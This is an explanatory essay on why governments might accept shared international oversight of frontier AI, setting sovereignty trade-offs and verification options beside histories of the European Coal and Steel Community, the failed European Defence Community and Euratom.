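# Why states accept shared oversight of frontier AI

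## What states give up when they share oversight of frontier AI

Governments usually supervise dangerous industries through their own ministries and inspectors. In a few fields they have also set up a shared body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states do with nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants. These are examples of pooled oversight, in which several states share a body that supervises an activity and has some power to demand information, inspect or decide.

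Since 2023, researchers and policymakers have called for shared oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Getting states to take part is an open problem, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the main difficulties for any body that would set safety standards and monitor compliance. The difficulty depends on what a state would have to give up, which varies greatly between arrangements.

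### Sovereignty, pooling and delegation

Opponents of shared oversight often appeal to sovereignty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines the term's core meaning as supreme authority within a territory. That authority need not cover every subject. European Union members, for example, are sovereign in defence but not in trade policy, which they run together.

*Rethinking the sovereign state model*, by the political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty: control over what crosses the border, effective rule at home, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states as a party able to make treaties. Shared oversight reduces freedom from outside authority, which is the sense that matters for AI. A state gives up some of this freedom by using its power to make treaties, so it remains sovereign in law after signing.

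A government that refuses to sign can keep full authority over AI at home and still have little control over harm from models built elsewhere. Ho and colleagues point out that people can use AI products across borders, and that the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders too.

States share authority in two ways. Pooling means deciding together under a rule that lets the others outvote any one state. Delegation means handing a task or decision to a body that acts without asking the states each time. Abbott and Biersteker (2024) complain in *Soft Pooling* that scholars often conflate the two, but an organisation can have much of one and little of the other. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) gives the International Maritime Organization as a case of pooling. Its member states settle shipping regulations by majority vote, while its staff of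 about 300 does little beyond secretarial work. The Andean Community, a group of South American states, delegates instead. Its secretariat drafts legislation and can take a member to court, yet every member keeps a veto over final decisions.

A state that pools authority may be outvoted on something it cares about, while a state that delegates authority may find that the body it set up follows its own agenda. States accept the risk of delegation partly to avoid constant negotiation and partly to make their promises to each other credible.

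Hooghe and Marks scored 72 international organisations on delegation and pooling for the year 2010 and found almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.02). But they found that members of organisations with a broad remit delegate more and pool less. They argue that this is because each added subject is another chance for a common decision to cause a government trouble at home. These organisations do quite different jobs from overseeing AI, but if the finding carries over, states might accept majority votes in a body that dealt only with, say, the reporting of very large training runs, and insist on a veto in one that ruled on AI in general.

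### What there is to oversee

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines frontier AI as the models trained with the most compute (amount of calculation) so far that may also threaten national security. Training compute is a practical measure because data centres are large and visible, few firms make the chips, and by 2024 a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had become a common trigger for extra scrutiny.

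The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations has become outdated. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer operations than that to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from its rival OpenAI to cap progress by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training (lower is better). Later training by trial and reward can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. A cap on loss would have restricted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3 model, because GPT-4.5 had the lower loss (0.876 against 0.902), even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's internal index of capability (149 against 137).

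So a common body would have to assess ability as well as size, which makes oversight more intrusive. An outsider can learn something about a data centre from its power supply, but someone has to test a model to find out what it can do.

Oversight could attach to training, to deployment or to the reporting of incidents. For training, a body would need to know in advance that a large run was coming, how large, and with what precautions. If it had the power to decide, it would rule on whether the run could start or continue. The harder part is checking that the declaration was true. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four checks:

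- that the declared models and their outputs came about as claimed;
- that the test results are genuine;
- that all computing in known data centres is accounted for;
- that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered stock of chips.

A cheat would go for whichever check is weakest, so the strength of the whole is roughly the strength of that one.

Overseeing deployment requires access to the finished model, so that independent testers can try it before release, and afterwards some record of how its owner uses it. The decision is whether the model may be released, and with what safeguards. Checking only products on public sale would miss large-scale uses that the public would never see, such as the disinformation operations, cyber attacks and unsafe internal research that Baker and colleagues mention.

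Incident reporting requires less from states. The body would want to know what happened, which system was involved and whether others were in danger, and it would have to decide what counts as reportable and whom to warn. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it may be unclear whether the system or its user, owner or manufacturer is at fault. It cites a count of 370 incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates incident reporting and cross-border exercises as relatively weak areas of current practice. It suggests building on a framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which countries report compatible facts but adapt the details to national policy.

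### A ladder of authority

A shared body's authority can range from being notified of an activity to owning it. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) finds that monitoring alone can range from voluntary reports to compulsory on-site inspections. For AI, we can conveniently separate five steps: notification, peer review of national rules, inspection, binding decisions and common ownership.

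How much authority states give an oversight body is separate from how binding their agreement is. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) classes the US–Soviet arms control treaties as strictly binding and precise, though they gave hardly any authority to a third party. Similarly, a state can be legally required to notify a body of its activities, or can voluntarily invite that body to inspect them.

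A state that agrees to **notification** tells the others about a training run, a release or an accident. It still makes all its own decisions and loses only some privacy and the ability to surprise others, though a rival can learn something about its schedule from even the date of a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a plan for reaching it, proposes that the United States and China begin by giving each other advance notice of major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds.

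In peer review, other states examine a country's AI rules and whether its regulator applies them. Reviewers need access to laws and officials, but not to models. The country can no longer call its rules adequate without risking that reviewers will publicly disagree. Bradley and Kelley describe this kind of enforcement as soft, because it works mainly through pressure from other governments.

Inspection lets outsiders enter data centres, read records and test models, so the state no longer controls who learns what. The secrets at risk include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms and data. A voluntary case from 2026 gives an idea of their value. Anthropic let METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study internal data and interview staff about how fast its research was speeding up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI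 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company then redacted much of the report because the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Inspectors from a rival power would presumably meet more resistance than METR, which is based in the same country as Anthropic.

The trade-off between inspection and secrecy is familiar from nuclear safeguards, and technology may one day ease it. Baker and colleagues describe security features built into chips, and devices attached to chips, that could check a declaration without revealing what the chips were computing. They expect that both could be circumvented until much more research is done. Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

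When oversight includes binding decisions, a majority of members, or an agency acting for them, can forbid a training run or a release, so a state gives up the final say over its own AI development. Later stages of the same draft treaty would ban training above a strict threshold, gather chips into fewer places and restrict some research. The loss is seldom final, because most arms control agreements, as Abbott and colleagues note, let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The value of that right in AI would depend on where the chips are, since a government that still has its data centres intact can leave and resume work the next day.

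Under **common ownership**, states jointly hold the chips, the models or the laboratory. Belfield sketches a partnership of the United States and its allies that would gradually take over frontier training from separate projects. For a leading state, this is the largest sacrifice of the arrangements compared here, because the state gives up its own capability and with it the means of returning to a separate project. A state that could never have afforded a frontier model gives up little and gains a share in one.

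### When a state would join

A simple participation condition puts these gains and losses side by side. It is an illustration devised for this purpose, and all its numbers are invented. A state joins when

security gain + economic gain > lost freedom of decision + exposed secrets + value of any lead it forgoes

The security gain is the fall in the chance of disaster multiplied by the damage a disaster would do. If the damage is 100 and joint oversight cuts the chance from 4% to 2%, the gain is 0.02 × 100 = 2. The table applies this calculation to a state that is behind in AI, a state that leads, and the same leader after it has become more worried.

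| State | Security gain | Economic gain | Lost freedom | Exposed secrets | Lead forgone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 against 1.5: joins |
| Leader | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 against 4: refuses |
| Leader that puts the unregulated risk at 7% | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 against 4: joins |

The leader accepts oversight once it estimates the unregulated risk at more than 6%. An economic benefit worth more than 2 would also persuade it, even if its risk estimate stayed the same. But the last row assumes that oversight still lowers the risk to 2%. If oversight only halved the risk, 7% would become 3.5%, the gain would be 3.5, and the leader would still refuse. Alarm about AI is therefore not enough to persuade the leader unless it also believes that oversight works.

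The follower's decision is less secure than it looks, because it should compare joining with what it can expect if it stays out. Suppose the other states would bring the chance down to 2.2% without it. Joining then adds only 0.2 to its security. That leaves 1.2 in favor of joining and 1.5 against, so the follower does better to stay out and benefit from the others' protection without giving anything up.

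Cheating raises the risk that remains under oversight and leaves honest members behind, but the condition has no separate term for it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement is enforceable only if all capacity sufficient to break it is under control. This requires stopping uncontrolled purchases, finding capacity already outside the regime, and preventing controlled capacity from leaving it. They add that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would let more actors cheat.

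The sum also leaves out domestic politics. It treats a state as a single actor with one set of interests, but many of the secrets and much of the lead belong to companies, which lobby. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists in the US Congress argued that strict safety rules would hand America's advantage to China. A government may turn down an agreement that would benefit the country because only those who would lose from it are organised. Hooghe and Marks expect governments to resist pooling when they fear losing an important constituency over a common decision.

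The condition also does not distinguish a bargain from a threat. Krasner separates contracts, which leave no party worse off than before, from coercion, in which a stronger state makes a weaker one worse off. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified AI rules should be able to import the most advanced chips. Access to those chips would appear in the follower's row as an economic gain of 1. But if the country could buy them freely before the agreement, that 1 represents avoiding a penalty for staying out.

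## Coal and steel, 1950 to 1952

In April 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common body, the High Authority, for fifty years. Their treaty took effect in July 1952. The High Authority was supranational, meaning that its decisions bound member states or their firms directly. The mines and steelworks kept their owners. The arrangement, called the European Coal and Steel Community, was the first of the institutions that became the European Union.

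Coal and steel were used for both reconstruction and weapons. Germany had occupied all or part of each of its five future partners during the Second World War, and its industry was recovering.

### The Ruhr Authority

The Ruhr, in western Germany, was the most industrialised region in Europe. French steelmakers needed its coal and coke (coal baked for use in blast furnaces), and French governments feared that Germany would use a recovered Ruhr to rearm. CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr*, a history from a research site at the University of Luxembourg, recounts that France first asked for international ownership of the mines and steelworks. Britain and the United States instead put a German administration in charge of running the mines in November 1947.

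France settled for the *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), which it signed with Britain, the United States, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The new authority divided the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German use and export. It could demand reports, question witnesses and examine records and installations, and it could order an end to discriminatory German prices and transport rates. These powers were strong, but they applied only to Germany, and none of the governments that signed accepted the same inspections at home.

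France, Germany, Britain and the United States had three votes each and the three small states had one each. Most decisions needed eight of the fifteen votes. The occupying powers cast Germany's votes until they judged that its government had taken on its duties under the agreement. Britain and the United States could outvote France if they had Germany's three votes, which gave them nine.

Most Germans resented the Ruhr Authority. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, saw it as useful only as the start of a European federation. According to CVCE, he called for extending it to other industrial regions, particularly those of France, Belgium and Luxembourg, which meant he would accept controls if other countries had them too.

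France was running out of time to find something better. By 1949 the United States clearly meant to create a sovereign Germany largely free of outside control (Alter and Steinberg, *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, 2007).

### The French offer

Jean Monnet, who ran France's planning commission, argued in a memorandum of 3 May 1950 that French steel could not compete with German steel, and that Germany was about to ask for permission to raise its steel capacity to 14 million tons. Nine days later, the US secretary of state summarized the memorandum in a telegram to Washington (Acheson 1950, *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*). Monnet expected France to resist the increase, then give way when the Americans insisted. He thought this would lead to German dumping, French tariffs and a return of the pre-war cartels, and that Germany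 would turn to the east, first for markets and then politically.

This argument concerns France's outside option, meaning what a state can expect if it stays out of an agreement. The Ruhr Authority still existed in 1950, but France could not count on keeping it. France could hope for a lasting say over German industry by offering to put its own under common control, but it had to make the offer while it still had some control to trade.

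Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced the plan on 9 May 1950. He proposed to place all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, whose decisions would bind its members (European Union, *Schuman Declaration May 1950*). Other European countries could join. Schuman said the plan would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". He also promised duty-free trade, supplies on identical terms and the modernisation of both industries. The High Authority would respect the powers of the Ruhr Authority only while they remained in force.

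Monnet and Schuman had moved fast and told almost nobody. According to Acheson's telegram, the cabinet approved the plan that same morning after a very short discussion, and nobody had consulted the French steel industry. One of Monnet's deputies admitted to the Americans that France might have to cut its coal capacity by as much as a fifth. The firms and miners who stood to lose had no chance to organise before the government committed itself. Adenauer, by contrast, received a personal message from Schuman over the preceding weekend, and he declared his support so quickly that American diplomats found it embarrassing.

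### What the other governments wanted

West Germany gave up little by accepting the offer, because the Allies already controlled most decisions about its coal and steel. Under the Schuman Plan it would share control of its own industry as an equal and gain a say over French industry. Schuman promised Adenauer that the Ruhr Authority would be abolished by the time the common market for coal and steel opened. He kept the promise, and the termination agreement, printed in the Dutch treaty series as Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen Nederland, België, de Verenigde Staten van Amerika, Frankrijk, Luxemburg* (1953), ended the 1949 agreement on the Authority on 10 February 1953.

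The harder issue for Germany was the structure of its industry. Ruhr steel companies owned coal mines, and a single agency sold the region's coal. France wanted to end both arrangements because German steelmakers who controlled the coal could deny it to their French competitors. Germany refused to dismantle its cartels unless it recovered full sovereignty and the other members accepted equivalent rules, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *America's role in the creation of Europe's postwar prosperity*. The prospect of German rearmament further strengthened Adenauer's position during the talks.

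Monnet had to turn to John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, whose legal adviser Robert Bowie helped broker the compromise. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (1996), a study of French diplomacy, concludes that the Community can be considered a bargain between West Germany and the United States. This understates France's role, since France made the offer and most of the demands. But France could not have obtained the break-up of the Ruhr combines without a stronger ally that still had legal power over Germany and wanted an agreement.

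The other four governments bargained mainly over markets. Italy had one of the least competitive steel industries in Europe and wanted time to build it up. Belgium had high-cost coal mines to protect. Both won the right to keep some protection for five years. Luxembourg made steel but had no coal of its own. Alter and Steinberg report that the Dutch objected to Monnet's plan for a highly independent planning body and insisted on a Council of Ministers to control it.

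Britain stayed out. On 25 May the French government invited it to the talks, and five days later tried to clear up misunderstandings about the plan's aims in its *Mémorandum du gouvernement français au gouvernement britannique sur le plan Schuman* (1950). France wanted participants to accept the principle of a binding authority before negotiating the details, and the British government would not commit itself in advance. Monnet had expected this, predicting in his own memorandum that Britain would change nothing that affected its arrangements with the Commonwealth.

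Britain also had less to gain, because it mined its own coal and already had three votes in the Ruhr Authority. It was willing to cooperate on coal and steel as long as nobody could outvote it. According to CVCE, the British preferred to take important questions to the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation, the body that coordinated Marshall aid, because decisions there had to be unanimous.

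| State | Security and political standing | Economic aims |
|---|---|---|
| France | A lasting say over the Ruhr once Allied controls ended | Ruhr coal and coke on equal terms; a modern steel industry |
| West Germany | Equal status and an end to the Ruhr Authority | Freedom to expand steel production |
| Italy | Slight; it had no part in the Ruhr agreement | Time and protection to build up its steel industry |
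| Belgium | Reassurance against German domination | Protection and aid for high-cost coal mines |
| Netherlands | Reassurance against German domination | Time for its industry to adjust; limits on central planning |
| Luxembourg | Reassurance against German domination | Fuel and markets for its steel |

Alter and Steinberg doubt that negotiations over a common market in coal and steel would have happened without the wider fear of German dominance. Security therefore explains why the talks began, though many of the terms reflect economic aims. For France the two motives were hard to separate. A Ruhr that could undersell French steel could also supply an army, so the same controls served both purposes.

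### The High Authority's powers

The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) gave the High Authority nine members, no more than two from any country. They served for six years, decided by majority and could not take instructions from any government (Articles 9 to 13). The member states delegated a great deal of power, since on many subjects the High Authority had to consult governments but did not need their consent.

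**Information (Articles 47 and 86).** The High Authority could collect any information its work required and send officials to verify it. In each country these officials had the same powers as national tax inspectors. A firm that withheld information or knowingly gave false figures risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continued. In return, the High Authority could not disclose trade secrets, including firms' costs and commercial relations, and a firm could sue for damages if a leak harmed it.

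Under Articles 49 and 50 of the Treaty of Paris, the High Authority could tax coal and steel production at up to 1% of average value, or more if two-thirds of the Council agreed. It could also borrow money to lend to firms. No government could cut off its funds by withholding a contribution.

**Investment (Article 54).** The High Authority could require firms to submit their investment programmes in advance. Its opinion was normally only advice, but if it found that a programme depended on subsidies or protection that the treaty prohibited, the firm could still go ahead only with its own money. Among the proposals for AI, the closest equivalent is advance notice of a large training run.

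**Prices and competition (Articles 60 to 66).** Firms had to publish their prices and charge comparable buyers the same, whatever their nationality. After consulting the Council, the High Authority could set maximum prices, or minimum prices in a crisis. Fines for breaking the price rules could reach twice the value of the irregular sales, or four times for a second offence. Cartel agreements were void, though firms could get permission for some joint buying or selling. Most mergers needed prior approval, and the High Authority could break up an illegal one and force the sale of the assets.

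**Production (Articles 58 and 59).** In a "manifest crisis" of falling demand, the High Authority could impose production quotas on firms, but only with the Council's consent. In a serious shortage, the Council had to agree unanimously on how to allocate supplies. If it could not, the High Authority allocated the coal and steel itself. A divided Council therefore gave the High Authority more power in a shortage, but could prevent it from imposing quotas in a glut. Alter and Steinberg explain that Monnet drafted the treaty with shortages in mind.

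National authorities had to enforce the High Authority's fines on firms, and only the Community's Court could suspend those fines (Article 92). The High Authority had less power over states. It could declare a government in breach, but it needed the approval of two-thirds of the Council to withhold payments or let the other members retaliate (Article 88). Unlike most arms control agreements, the treaty had no withdrawal clause. It also left wages and most trade policy to governments.

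### The checks on it

The Council of Ministers had one minister from each of the six states. Where the treaty required the Council's consent, a proposal normally needed four votes, including one from a state that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value, which in practice meant France or Germany. On a 3–3 split, a High Authority proposal could still pass if two states of that size supported it (Article 28). The states pooled control but gave the largest producers more weight, so the small states could not outvote France and Germany together, though neither of those two had a veto alone.

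Governments, the Council and firms could challenge the High Authority before a Court of seven judges. The Court could annul a decision for exceeding the High Authority's powers, breaking procedure, violating the treaty or abusing power. It could not normally review the economic judgement behind a decision (Article 33). A government that foresaw "fundamental and persistent disturbances" to its economy could also ask the High Authority for a remedy and appeal to the Court if the answer did not satisfy it (Article 37).

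National parliaments could choose the Assembly's 78 members from their own ranks. The Assembly could not make law, but it debated the High Authority's annual report in public and could force all of the Authority's nine members to resign by a two-thirds vote (Article 24).

### What happened in use

The common market for coal opened in February 1953, but according to Alter and Steinberg no tariffs or quotas were in operation at the time, so abolishing them was mainly symbolic. The real barriers were cheap state loans, tax breaks, freight rates and price controls, and the governments kept many of these. France continued to control its domestic steel prices in violation of the treaty, Germany subsidised its steelmakers through the tax system, and Italy's exemptions lasted beyond their five-year limit.

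Firms ignored the rules too. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most of them did not comply with its price policies and decided to let prices differ from the published lists by up to 2.5%. French and Italian steel producers challenged this concession in the Court, which declared it illegal. Alter and Steinberg find it ironic that the High Authority was the only party anyone really held to the rules. The Court could also take years to change a government's policy. Dutch coal producers challenged a German bonus for miners in 1956 and won in 1961, but Germany did not repeal the bonus until 1964.

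The most important test came with the coal glut of the late 1950s. As stocks piled up, the High Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis so that it could impose production and import quotas. Several member states resisted, according to Time's *Western Europe Old Habits*. Ludwig Erhard, West Germany's economics minister, opposed quotas. Italy and Luxembourg wanted to keep buying cheaper American coal. The French hinted that they might disobey an order to cut production, because helping Belgium this way would shift unemployment to France.

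In May 1959 France, Germany and Italy voted against the High Authority's plan, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for it. Laybourn (1959), in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, a report for *Le Monde*, notes that the plan would have passed if only one of the two big producers, France and Germany, had opposed it. Italy's support alone would not have been enough, since four votes did not count as a majority unless they included France or Germany.

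Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister in the chair, denied that the Council was taking away a treaty power. He told reporters that most ministers did not think the crisis was general and thought it wrong for a supranational body to restrict the output of individual firms. Yet the treaty provided for such restrictions in a manifest crisis. The ministers were unwilling to let the High Authority cut their own production, but they agreed to help Belgium, which had threatened to cut its coal market off from the rest of the Community. They raised the aid for Belgium's partly unemployed miners from $2 million to $5 million and allowed new subsidies for its mines.

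The Council first declared a manifest crisis in 1981, for steel. By then the European Commission had taken over the High Authority's work, and the quotas covered about 80% of steel products. Alter and Steinberg give several reasons why the Council acted then. Governments had finally agreed that Europe had too many steelworks, and years of expensive national rescues had failed. The United States was accusing European firms of dumping, which gave governments a shared problem abroad. Ministers could also blame the Commission for closures. And because the treaty would expire in 2002, governments could grant extraordinary powers without giving them up permanently. Still, governments kept rescuing their own producers, and compliance with the quotas and subsidy rules remained poor.

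Historians have generally judged the economic results harshly. Gillingham's *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945–1955* (1991) argues that the Community restored the old European economy without reforming it and left the giant Ruhr producers dominant. Alter and Steinberg call the Community mainly a "paper tiger", which governments used when enough of them wanted a common response and otherwise ignored. The political scientist Ernst Haas, who based a theory of integration on the Community's early years, judged it more favourably and saw the 1954 price concession as a sign of flexibility.

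Gillingham judges the Schuman Plan's political results more favourably, crediting it with ending the contest for control of heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise Europe, and with starting the partnership between France and Germany. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* suggests that the Community succeeded partly because the unenforceable safeguards against the Ruhr combines turned out to be unnecessary. American coking coal became cheap and plentiful, so France no longer depended on the Ruhr, and German industry was in no position to dominate the European market in the 1950s. The High Authority therefore never had to restrain a German government determined to defy it, and its record on prices and subsidies gives little reason to think it could have.

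## The European army and Euratom, 1950 to 1957

The six governments were still negotiating the coal and steel treaty when France proposed to merge their armies in a similar way. The French parliament rejected the plan in 1954. Three years later the same six states agreed to let a common body own nuclear material and inspect nuclear plants, but France first made sure its weapons programme would be exempt.

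### The Pleven Plan

After war broke out in Korea in June 1950, the United States wanted West German soldiers to help defend Western Europe. West Germany had no army, and France did not want it to have one. On 24 October the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed to the National Assembly that Germans serve in a European army (*Statement by René Pleven on the establishment of a European army*, 1950). The army would have a common budget and a European defence minister, and each country's troops would join it in the smallest possible units, so there would be no German divisions and no German defence ministry.

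Pleven said that his government had hoped to leave defence until the coal and steel plan had made people more used to the idea of a European Community. His plan for a European army treated countries unequally. France and other countries that already had forces would keep command of the troops they did not put into it. West Germany had no forces, so all of its soldiers would be under European command.

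### What the treaty would have pooled

The six states signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. According to the historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol, German negotiators had by then removed the most discriminatory clauses. West Germany would have a defence ministry after all, and a group of commissioners would replace the proposed single minister, who would presumably have been French.

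The *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community* (1952), in the U.S. Senate's English text, prohibits members from keeping national armed forces, with listed exceptions. The Community's executive, the Commissariat, had the same nine-member design as the High Authority for coal and steel.

| Subject | Common control | Left to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | One uniform and one system of training; national units grouped into mixed army corps; a NATO commander in wartime | Police; forces for overseas territories, Berlin, Austria and UN missions; the decision to mobilise |
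| Budget | One annual budget, with spending divided by a two-thirds vote of ministers | A veto over the total and over each state's contribution |
| Procurement | Commissariat contracts, normally with the lowest bidder of any member nationality | Consultation on the programmes |
| Arms industry | No production, import, export or research without a Commissariat licence | A right to general licences for the permitted national forces |

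The European army treaty went much further than the coal and steel treaty. For example, if a government objected to the stationing of European troops on its territory, two-thirds of the Council of Ministers could overrule it (Article 77). The licensing rule in Article 107 covered atomic weapons, and violators could be fined up to fifty times the value of the illegal arms. A French government that wanted an atomic bomb for its forces in Europe would have needed permission from a body in which it held at most two of nine seats. The licensing rule is probably the nearest 1950s precedent for proposals to require companies to get a licence before training a frontier AI model.

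### The French refusal

West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the treaty. Italy decided to wait for France, where successive premiers put off the vote, as Deschamps (1997) recounts in *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty*. Pierre Mendès-France, who took office in June 1954, had doubts about the treaty and asked the other five governments to make it less supranational. When they refused, he would not stake his government's survival on ratifying it.

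On 30 August 1954 opponents in the National Assembly moved a *question préalable*, a motion on whether a subject is worth discussing at all. They won by 319 votes to 264, so the Assembly rejected the treaty without voting on its text. According to the party breakdown in Time's *France*, all 99 Communists and all but six of the 73 Gaullists opposed the treaty, the Christian democrats of the MRP supported it by 86 to 2, and the Socialists and Radicals split. If the 53 Socialist rebels had followed their party's line, the motion would have failed by 317 to 266.

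Mendès-France and his cabinet abstained. *Time* wrote that he might have been able to push the treaty through, but his defenders argued a full debate would have increased the majority against it to about 115.

Opponents had several reasons, and different parties cared about different ones:

- **German arms.** Many deputies remembered the occupation and opposed any German rearmament. The changes of 1952 made this worse, because the treaty now treated Germany much more like an equal.
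- **The French army.** Gaullists and Communists called the treaty an unacceptable surrender of sovereignty. France was also losing a war in Indochina until Mendès-France negotiated a ceasefire in July 1954, and the nationalist right feared that the treaty would weaken the army further. France could keep separate forces overseas, but only if they did not compromise its contribution to the European army.
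- **A smaller Soviet threat.** Stalin died in March 1953 and the Korean War ended that July. The danger that had justified the plan seemed less pressing, while the sacrifice was as large as ever.
- **Britain's absence.** Édouard Herriot, the 82-year-old honorary president of the Assembly, said this alone would be enough to make him vote against. He also complained that the treaty let Germany withdraw but not France.
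- **Nuclear weapons.** Influential people in France believed that the treaty would close off the option of a French bomb, according to Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*.

The Assembly that voted on the treaty was also less friendly than the one to which Pleven had presented his plan. Mourlon-Druol notes that the elections of June 1951 weakened the pro-European parties and strengthened the Gaullists and Communists. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American strategy in Europe if France rejected the treaty, but Skogmar judges that this pressure backfired.

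### A German army after all

Britain led the search for a substitute. In October 1954 the six states and Britain agreed to form the Western European Union, which would monitor limits on German rearmament, and in May 1955 West Germany joined NATO with a national army. Chancellor Adenauer promised that his country would not manufacture atomic, chemical or biological weapons on its territory.

Skogmar does not consider this a fully reliable guarantee. Adenauer's declaration referred to a legal doctrine that can release a state from its promises when circumstances change fundamentally, and the Western European Union's treaty ran only until 1998. The Union had no supranational powers, and its limits did not apply equally to all members.

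France completed its ratification of these agreements in March 1955, seven months after rejecting the European army. Mourlon-Druol points out that they gave West Germany far more than the rejected treaty would have, so fear of German soldiers cannot by itself explain the rejection. The agreements met two of France's other objections by leaving French forces under French control and including Britain. It is hard to tell which mattered more. Refusing had also become a worse option for France by then, because its allies were determined to rearm Germany with or without its consent.

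### Why France wanted Euratom

After coal and steel, Monnet turned to nuclear energy. He expected less resistance there because the industry was new and had few established interests. At about the same time, the Dutch foreign minister proposed a common market, which would remove barriers to trade in all goods among the six. The French government supported neither proposal in April 1955, as the historian Frances Lynch notes, but it signed treaties for both two years later.

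Much of the appeal of a nuclear community was the prospect of an enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily, and enriched uranium can be used in reactors or bombs. The process was extremely expensive. In 1956 American enrichment plants used about 12% of the electricity produced in the United States. France had asked Britain for the technology, and Britain was interested, but the United States blocked a deal in February 1955.

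The following month France's National Defence Committee ruled out a European nuclear force. It also concluded that France could not afford a complete civil and military programme alone, and told the foreign minister to look for European partners. Deschamps explains in *Euratom and France's military plans* that France expected to be able to spend more of its own money on weapons if the other five helped to pay for civil nuclear power.

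Monnet, by contrast, wanted a community with exclusively peaceful purposes. His Action Committee, which brought together party and trade union leaders from the six countries, called for one in January 1956. Such a community would have ruled out national nuclear weapons in both France and Germany. Both supporters and opponents of a French bomb therefore backed Euratom.

### The bargain with West Germany

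German industry, which was about ten years behind in nuclear technology, was hostile to Euratom. It hoped to catch up with American and British help, since it thought France had little to teach. Erhard, the economics minister, saw Euratom as a way to impose French state planning. Franz-Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic energy, told the Americans that without Britain Euratom would consist of "five blinds and one half-blind", the half-blind being France. Strauss admitted privately that he also wanted to keep open the option of German nuclear weapons.

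West Germany and the Benelux countries cared more about the common market than about Euratom, although German industry disliked a customs union without Britain. Most people in France who followed the issue doubted that the French economy could withstand the competition. The French government wanted to agree on Euratom first and leave the common market for later, which would have given West Germany little reason to sign. The foreign ministers met in Venice in May 1956 and decided to negotiate the two treaties together.

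The United States also influenced Germany's choice. German companies hoped for a direct nuclear agreement with Washington, which would have given them a good alternative to Euratom. Dulles told the six that a genuinely integrated community could expect substantially greater American resources than separate countries could. But Skogmar records that the United States signed separate nuclear agreements with both France and Germany in June 1956, so Germany would still have had some American support outside Euratom.

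The talks broke down in October. That month, according to a summary by CVCE, the French defence minister wrote to the prime minister, Guy Mollet, insisting that any treaty must leave France able to make nuclear weapons. In the Suez crisis that followed, American pressure forced Britain and France to abandon an attack on Egypt. The crisis disrupted Europe's oil supplies and made nuclear power look more urgent. It also convinced French leaders that they needed a bomb as soon as possible.

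Adenauer went ahead with a planned visit to Paris during the crisis. *The Relance Européenne and the Nuclear Dimension of Franco-German Rapprochement* describes how he and Mollet agreed on 6 November on the outlines of a compromise covering both treaties. France made concessions on the common market and Germany on Euratom, according to CVCE's *Das Scheitern von Euratom*. The six signed both treaties in Rome on 25 March 1957.

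### Ownership and inspection

The Euratom treaty (English text in CVCE 1997) made the Community the owner of all "special fissionable materials", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, that were subject to its inspections in the six member countries (Article 86). Germany had resisted common ownership, and an earlier draft had replaced it with a system of leases. But in May 1956 the United States made its help conditional on Euratom having authority over fuel "as complete as if Euratom owned" it, which probably helped to bring common ownership back.

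Common ownership of the material changed less than it might seem, because the companies and governments holding it kept the "widest rights" to use and consume it (Article 87) and bore any gain or loss in its value (Article 89). This was much weaker than the common ownership proposed for AI.

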